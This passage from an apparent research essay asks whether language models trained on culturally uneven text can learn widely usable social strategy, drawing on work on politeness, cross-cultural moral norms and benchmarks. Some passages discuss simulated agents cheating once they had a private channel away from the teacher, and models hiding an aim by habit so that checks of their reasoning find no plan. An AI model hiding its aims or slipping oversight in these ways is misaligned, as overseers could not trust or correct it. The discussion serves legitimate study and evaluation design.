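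In a negotiation between models, a seller can overstate the lowest acceptable price, and a buyer can invent a rival offer. Sinha and colleagues measured agreements, earnings and the length of negotiations, not whether the players' statements were true, so a low offer in Punjabi is no evidence that a model is more or less honest in that language. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' test of insurance slogans shows which one GPT recommends in Chinese, not which one would persuade a Chinese customer.

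Models can cheat in simulations when the situation encourages it. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated a class in which agents faced hard assignments and strict rules about late work. The students began cheating once they had a private room where they could talk without the teacher. To adapt the simulation for comparing cultures, researchers could first ask people from two societies to judge specific lies, such as copying homework for a cousin or exaggerating a competitor's offer. They could then check whether a model told the lies that people in each society accept and avoided the ones they condemn.

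The results would still need careful interpretation, because an assistant trained to be honest may refuse to invent a rival offer even if it knows that local buyers do. Asking it to predict what a seller will believe would test that knowledge without requiring it to lie. Its predictions may be unreliable, though, since GPT-5 did poorly at estimating how bargaining norms differ between societies.

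## Whether skewed text can still teach widely usable social strategy

It is tempting to conclude from an uneven corpus that a language model can have only a narrow and mostly Western kind of social skill. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Effective social strategy differs between societies.
2. Text records some societies, and some kinds of conduct, far more than others.
3. A language model learns only the strategies that its text displays.
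4. Its tacit social strategy is therefore narrow and biased.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the same social strategies worked everywhere, a model could learn them from American text alone. If text covered all societies and conduct evenly, a model would inherit no skew from it. And if a model could work out strategies that nobody had written down, gaps in the text would matter less. Each premise is true only in a weaker form than the conclusion needs.

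### Moral rules that societies share

Societies may differ less in their basic social rules than the contrast between Tehran and Ohio suggests. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested Morality-as-Cooperation, the theory that moral rules solve problems of cooperation that arise in every society. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour.

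The researchers used an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies from around the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

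| Behaviour that people call good | Share of societies with a record of it |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 15% |

A low percentage doesn't mean that other societies reject the rule. Ethnographers had not set out to record these seven behaviours, and more of the behaviours turned up in societies that had more paragraphs written about them. The figure for dividing resources is low partly because the researchers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, not general praise of sharing.

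Two of the article's three authors did the first round of coding. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with them only moderately about which paragraphs counted. But the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval, so the finding that no society condemns these behaviours is more reliable than the percentages.

A newcomer almost anywhere can therefore expect people to approve of returning a favour or leaving their belongings alone. Knowing these norms is useful, but the newcomer also needs the skill to apply them. People in both Iran and the United States value respect for superiors, but an employee still has to know whether respect means accepting the boss's offer of coffee or declining it.

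Curry and colleagues could record only whether a rule was present, not which rule took priority when two conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with family ahead of the group in some and behind it in others. People need strategy most in these conflicts. In a comment printed with the article, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow what is right rather than their fathers. Both valued family and justice, but an official who wanted the son's testimony would have to approach a follower of Confucius differently from a follower of Xunzi.

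Even when people share a rule, they can interpret it in their own favour. Another comment, by Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Someone who wants to persuade them therefore has to know which version of fairness each will accept.

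### Politeness and its East Asian critics

Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) makes the best-known case for shared principles of tact. They compared English with Tamil, from southern India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found that speakers of these unrelated languages construct polite remarks in remarkably similar ways. They explained the similarity by face, a person's public self-image, which includes the wish to act without interference (negative face) and the wish for other people's approval (positive face). Requests, criticism and even offers can threaten face, so speakers soften them, hint at them or avoid them.

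Brown and Levinson also proposed a formula for how serious a threat is:

threat = distance + power + imposition

Distance depends on how well the two people know each other, power is the listener's power over the speaker, and imposition is how serious an intrusion the act is in that culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two colleagues know each other slightly (2) and have the same rank (0). In one city, asking what someone earns is a serious intrusion (6), and in another it is small talk (1). Adding the three values gives a threat of 8 in the first city and 3 in the second, so the same person would apologize for asking in the first and ask outright in the second. On this account, someone who moves between the cities needs new values for the formula but can keep the formula.

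Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, argued that the theory takes Western individuals as its model. Pizziconi sets out their case in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* and disputes much of it. Matsumoto held that Japanese speakers care less about freedom from interference (negative face) than about their place in a network of relationships. For example, people meeting for the first time use a set phrase that literally asks the other person to treat them favourably. The phrase is polite even though it makes a demand, which under the theory should threaten negative face.

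Japanese speakers also have to choose verb forms according to their relationship with the listener, even for a remark that threatens nobody, such as "Today is Saturday." Ide called this discernment, which means using the form the situation requires rather than picking a tactic to get one's way.

Pizziconi replies that Japanese speakers use tactics too. Instead of bluntly telling someone they are overexcited, they may ask it as a tentative question, much as an English speaker says "I don't think John's plan is good" instead of calling it bad. Pizziconi thinks cultures differ in what counts as losing or gaining face and in how openly people must attend to it, but protect face by similar means. Pizziconi agrees with critics, though, that Brown and Levinson neglected fixed norms and said too little about how each culture ranks impositions.

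In *Chinese Politeness* (2023), the linguist Rong Chen takes a similar position on Chinese. Chen recalls finding that Brown and Levinson's theory explained how Americans respond to compliments, while a rival theory's principle of modesty explained how Chinese people do. But in a later chapter, "In Comparison with English", Chen rejects the idea of an East-West divide. English speakers also press offers on people, and Chen argues that even the drastic differences in how people lie in English and Chinese come from similar motives.

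Particular customs change quickly despite shared motives. According to another chapter, *Diachronic Stability and Change*, Chinese speakers went from overwhelmingly rejecting compliments to overwhelmingly accepting them in 17 years. Hosts also offered guests much less food at the end of dinner than they had 14 years earlier. Chen treats the old and new habits as variations on one theme, but a model that learned Chinese manners from older text could turn down praise that most people would now accept. The first premise therefore holds for particular moves, which differ between decades as well as societies, but much less well for the reasons behind them.

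### How much text a small share is

A society's text can be a tiny share of a corpus and still be more than anyone could read. FineWeb2 has 60 billion words of Indonesian. That is little text per inhabitant of Indonesia, but a child hears perhaps 100 million words in ten years, so it equals what about 600 children hear in that time. If only 1% of it showed people dealing with one another, that would still be 600 million words.

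The comparison overstates how much the text can teach, because children also see faces, try things out and get corrected, whereas much of the web consists of advertisements and official notices. A small amount of well-chosen writing can be more useful. Curry and colleagues' paragraphs contained about 600,000 words, or 10,000 per society, and yielded an average of 4.4 of the seven rules for each. Anthropologists had observed those societies at length, though, and the researchers had picked out the relevant passages.

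The second premise holds for most of the world's languages, because they have little text of any kind. It also holds for conduct that people seldom write down, because reporting bias would leave the same gaps in a larger corpus.

A model may also learn less than it could from the text it does have. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, explain that training a statistical model to do well on average improves its results in common situations but makes them worse in rare ones. Small groups and people with little text in the corpus get the worse results, and the model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Larger models ought to face less of a trade-off, but Haneda and colleagues found that knowledge first recorded in English had a greater advantage in larger models.

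### Combining principles with a local description

The third premise is the weakest. People can act sensibly in an unfamiliar place by combining general principles with a description of local conditions. A traveller who understands why people play down their own claims, and then hears that Iranian guests decline food at first, may guess that they should also respond modestly to a compliment. Chen similarly divides the theory of politeness into a universal account of face and a local version for Chinese politeness. A language model that had learned both the general principles and the local description could follow a custom without having read any scenes in which people practise it.

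Some evidence suggests that models can carry social judgments from one language to another. In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) trained a multilingual model on English requests that people had rated for politeness, then had it classify requests in nine other languages, including Hindi, Korean and Hungarian. The model was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In six of the nine languages, however, it was at least 10 percentage points less accurate than native speakers.

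Several features of the test made transfer easier. The model had already learned all nine languages from ordinary text, so only the politeness ratings were new. Every request came from discussions between Wikipedia editors, who share many habits whatever language they write in. Srinivasan and Choi also tested the model only on the most and least polite requests, and they had screened out annotators whose ratings were far from the model's confident predictions. The 81% is therefore good evidence that some signs of politeness carry over between languages, but it probably overstates how well.

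One influential view of language models seems to support the third premise. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should think of models less as intelligent agents than as something like print, libraries or markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a chatbot's help with a cover letter comes from thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers. If most of those people were American, the letter will probably suit an American employer.

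But passing on what people have recorded can involve more than repeating it. A market price, one of Farrell and colleagues' comparisons, sums up knowledge that no single buyer or seller has. They also expect that models could find patterns in human culture that no individual can see. Their view therefore supports the weaker premise that a model's strategies draw on recorded material, which the model may combine in ways nobody recorded. These combinations are likely to be least reliable in rare or new situations, where people most need them.

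Post-training can also teach a model strategies that don't appear in any text. If a developer rewards a model for closing sales, the model may discover which messages work on customers. Its strategy would then depend on the customers it practised on, who might be no more varied than the people who write web pages.

So far, models have had mixed success at using written descriptions to guide behavior. They missed much of what Goodall and colleagues' ethnographic texts contained, and the agents that González Bonorino and colleagues built from profiles of small societies refused offers far more often than people in those societies did. The models tested on taarof often broke rules that English-language guides state explicitly. Better models may overcome these failures, but even a model that interpreted a description perfectly couldn't learn from it what the writer failed to put into words, such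 as how a sincere refusal sounds.

### Breadth, depth and bias

The argument's conclusion that a model's strategy is "narrow and biased" conflates three properties. Breadth is the number of societies whose strategies a model can use when it has reason to. Depth is how well it has mastered each society's strategies. Bias is its tendency to use one society's strategies when nothing in the prompt calls for them.

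The table shows three imaginary models. The percentages are the share of social situations that each model handles well when given the country.

| Model | United States | Japan | Iran | Ghana | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | American |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | American |
| C | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% | American |

Model A has detailed social knowledge of many societies, B has shallow knowledge of many, and C has detailed knowledge of only one. All three have the same bias, so a survey that names no country can't distinguish between them. A test that covers only situations in the United States can't separate A from C. If users in Accra complained about all three, adding a sentence that gives the location would largely fix A, while B and C would need to learn more.

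Most of the evidence that models are WEIRD comes from surveys that name no country, so it concerns bias. The taarof results are better evidence of breadth and depth. DeepSeek V3 did far better in Persian than in English, so it had learned some Iranian manners that its English replies seldom showed. Even in Persian, it fell well short of native speakers. In Bangla, most models erred towards too much respect, which shows both a lack of depth and a bias that isn't Western.

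Skill with one culture's norms doesn't establish skill with others either. Training brought Llama 3 close to native speakers on scenarios calling for taarof, but that result doesn't show how it would behave in Ghana, or even how it would handle Iranian customs that the benchmark omits. GPT-5's poor estimates of how bargaining norms vary are a reason to doubt its breadth, but they are even less direct evidence, because a model could haggle well in a given market without being able to predict how customers there would answer a survey.

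A corpus affects the three properties differently. A society's share of the text mainly shapes the default, while depth depends more on how much informative text about that society the model has learned from. Doubling the text from every society could add depth, but the shares would stay the same and much of the bias would remain. A developer could reduce the bias by cutting American text, but the model would learn nothing new about Iran.

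A model's tacit social strategy is therefore likely to be biased and uneven in depth, but it need not be narrow, at least among societies with a large written record.

### Managing impressions by habit

The same distinctions apply to a more worrying social skill, managing impressions, which people often do without planning to. A bored guest mentions an early start the next day, and an employee who hopes for promotion asks the boss for advice, perhaps without ever admitting the motive. A language model might similarly choose words that make a good impression or hide an aim because such words usually follow in that kind of situation, without first working out that they would help. Someone checking its written reasoning would then find no plan.

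Cultural skew is a poor reason to think that models can't hide an aim by habit, because doing so requires deep knowledge of one society rather than some knowledge of many. A model trained only on text from London and New York would have plenty of examples of people concealing what they want. This ability depends more on factors such as whether the text includes the speaker's motive as well as the innocent remark, and whether training for honesty suppresses the habit or only some of its more obvious forms. The model would also need an aim that it had reason to hide.

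Existing evidence covers only mild cases. Salecha and colleagues found that models shifted their questionnaire answers towards admired traits without being told to. Models tested on taarof sometimes insisted on paying when custom required it, though none was built to reason at length before replying. But a ritual offer doesn't deceive anyone who knows the ritual, and the researchers had assigned the models their roles. Neither result shows that a model can hide an aim from someone who would object to it. To test that, researchers could give a model a private goal in a role-play, make it reply without reasoning first, and ask people from several societies to guess the goal.

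The skew has more influence on which tactics a model would use, particularly if it acts by habit. A model that reasons first can take the listener's background into account. When Miao and colleagues told larger models to work out the user's background before answering, the models became much better at acting on it. A model acting by habit skips that step, so it is more likely to fall back on its defaults. These would probably be tactics that are common in its text and popular with raters, such as praise and reassuring explanations, and it would seldom try going through a respected uncle.

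Those tactics might also work on people who aren't American. A listener who shares a convention may find it natural, but can also see through it more easily. A Tehran taxi driver's ritual refusal of payment, for example, misleads only foreigners. Similarly, someone unused to the warmth of American offices may take "we'd love to work with you again" as a promise. Another listener may distrust such enthusiasm from a stranger, and then the tactic fails. Reviewers who all come from one society could therefore misjudge a model, either by missing a tactic that they regard as ordinary manners or by mistaking an unfamiliar courtesy for deceit.
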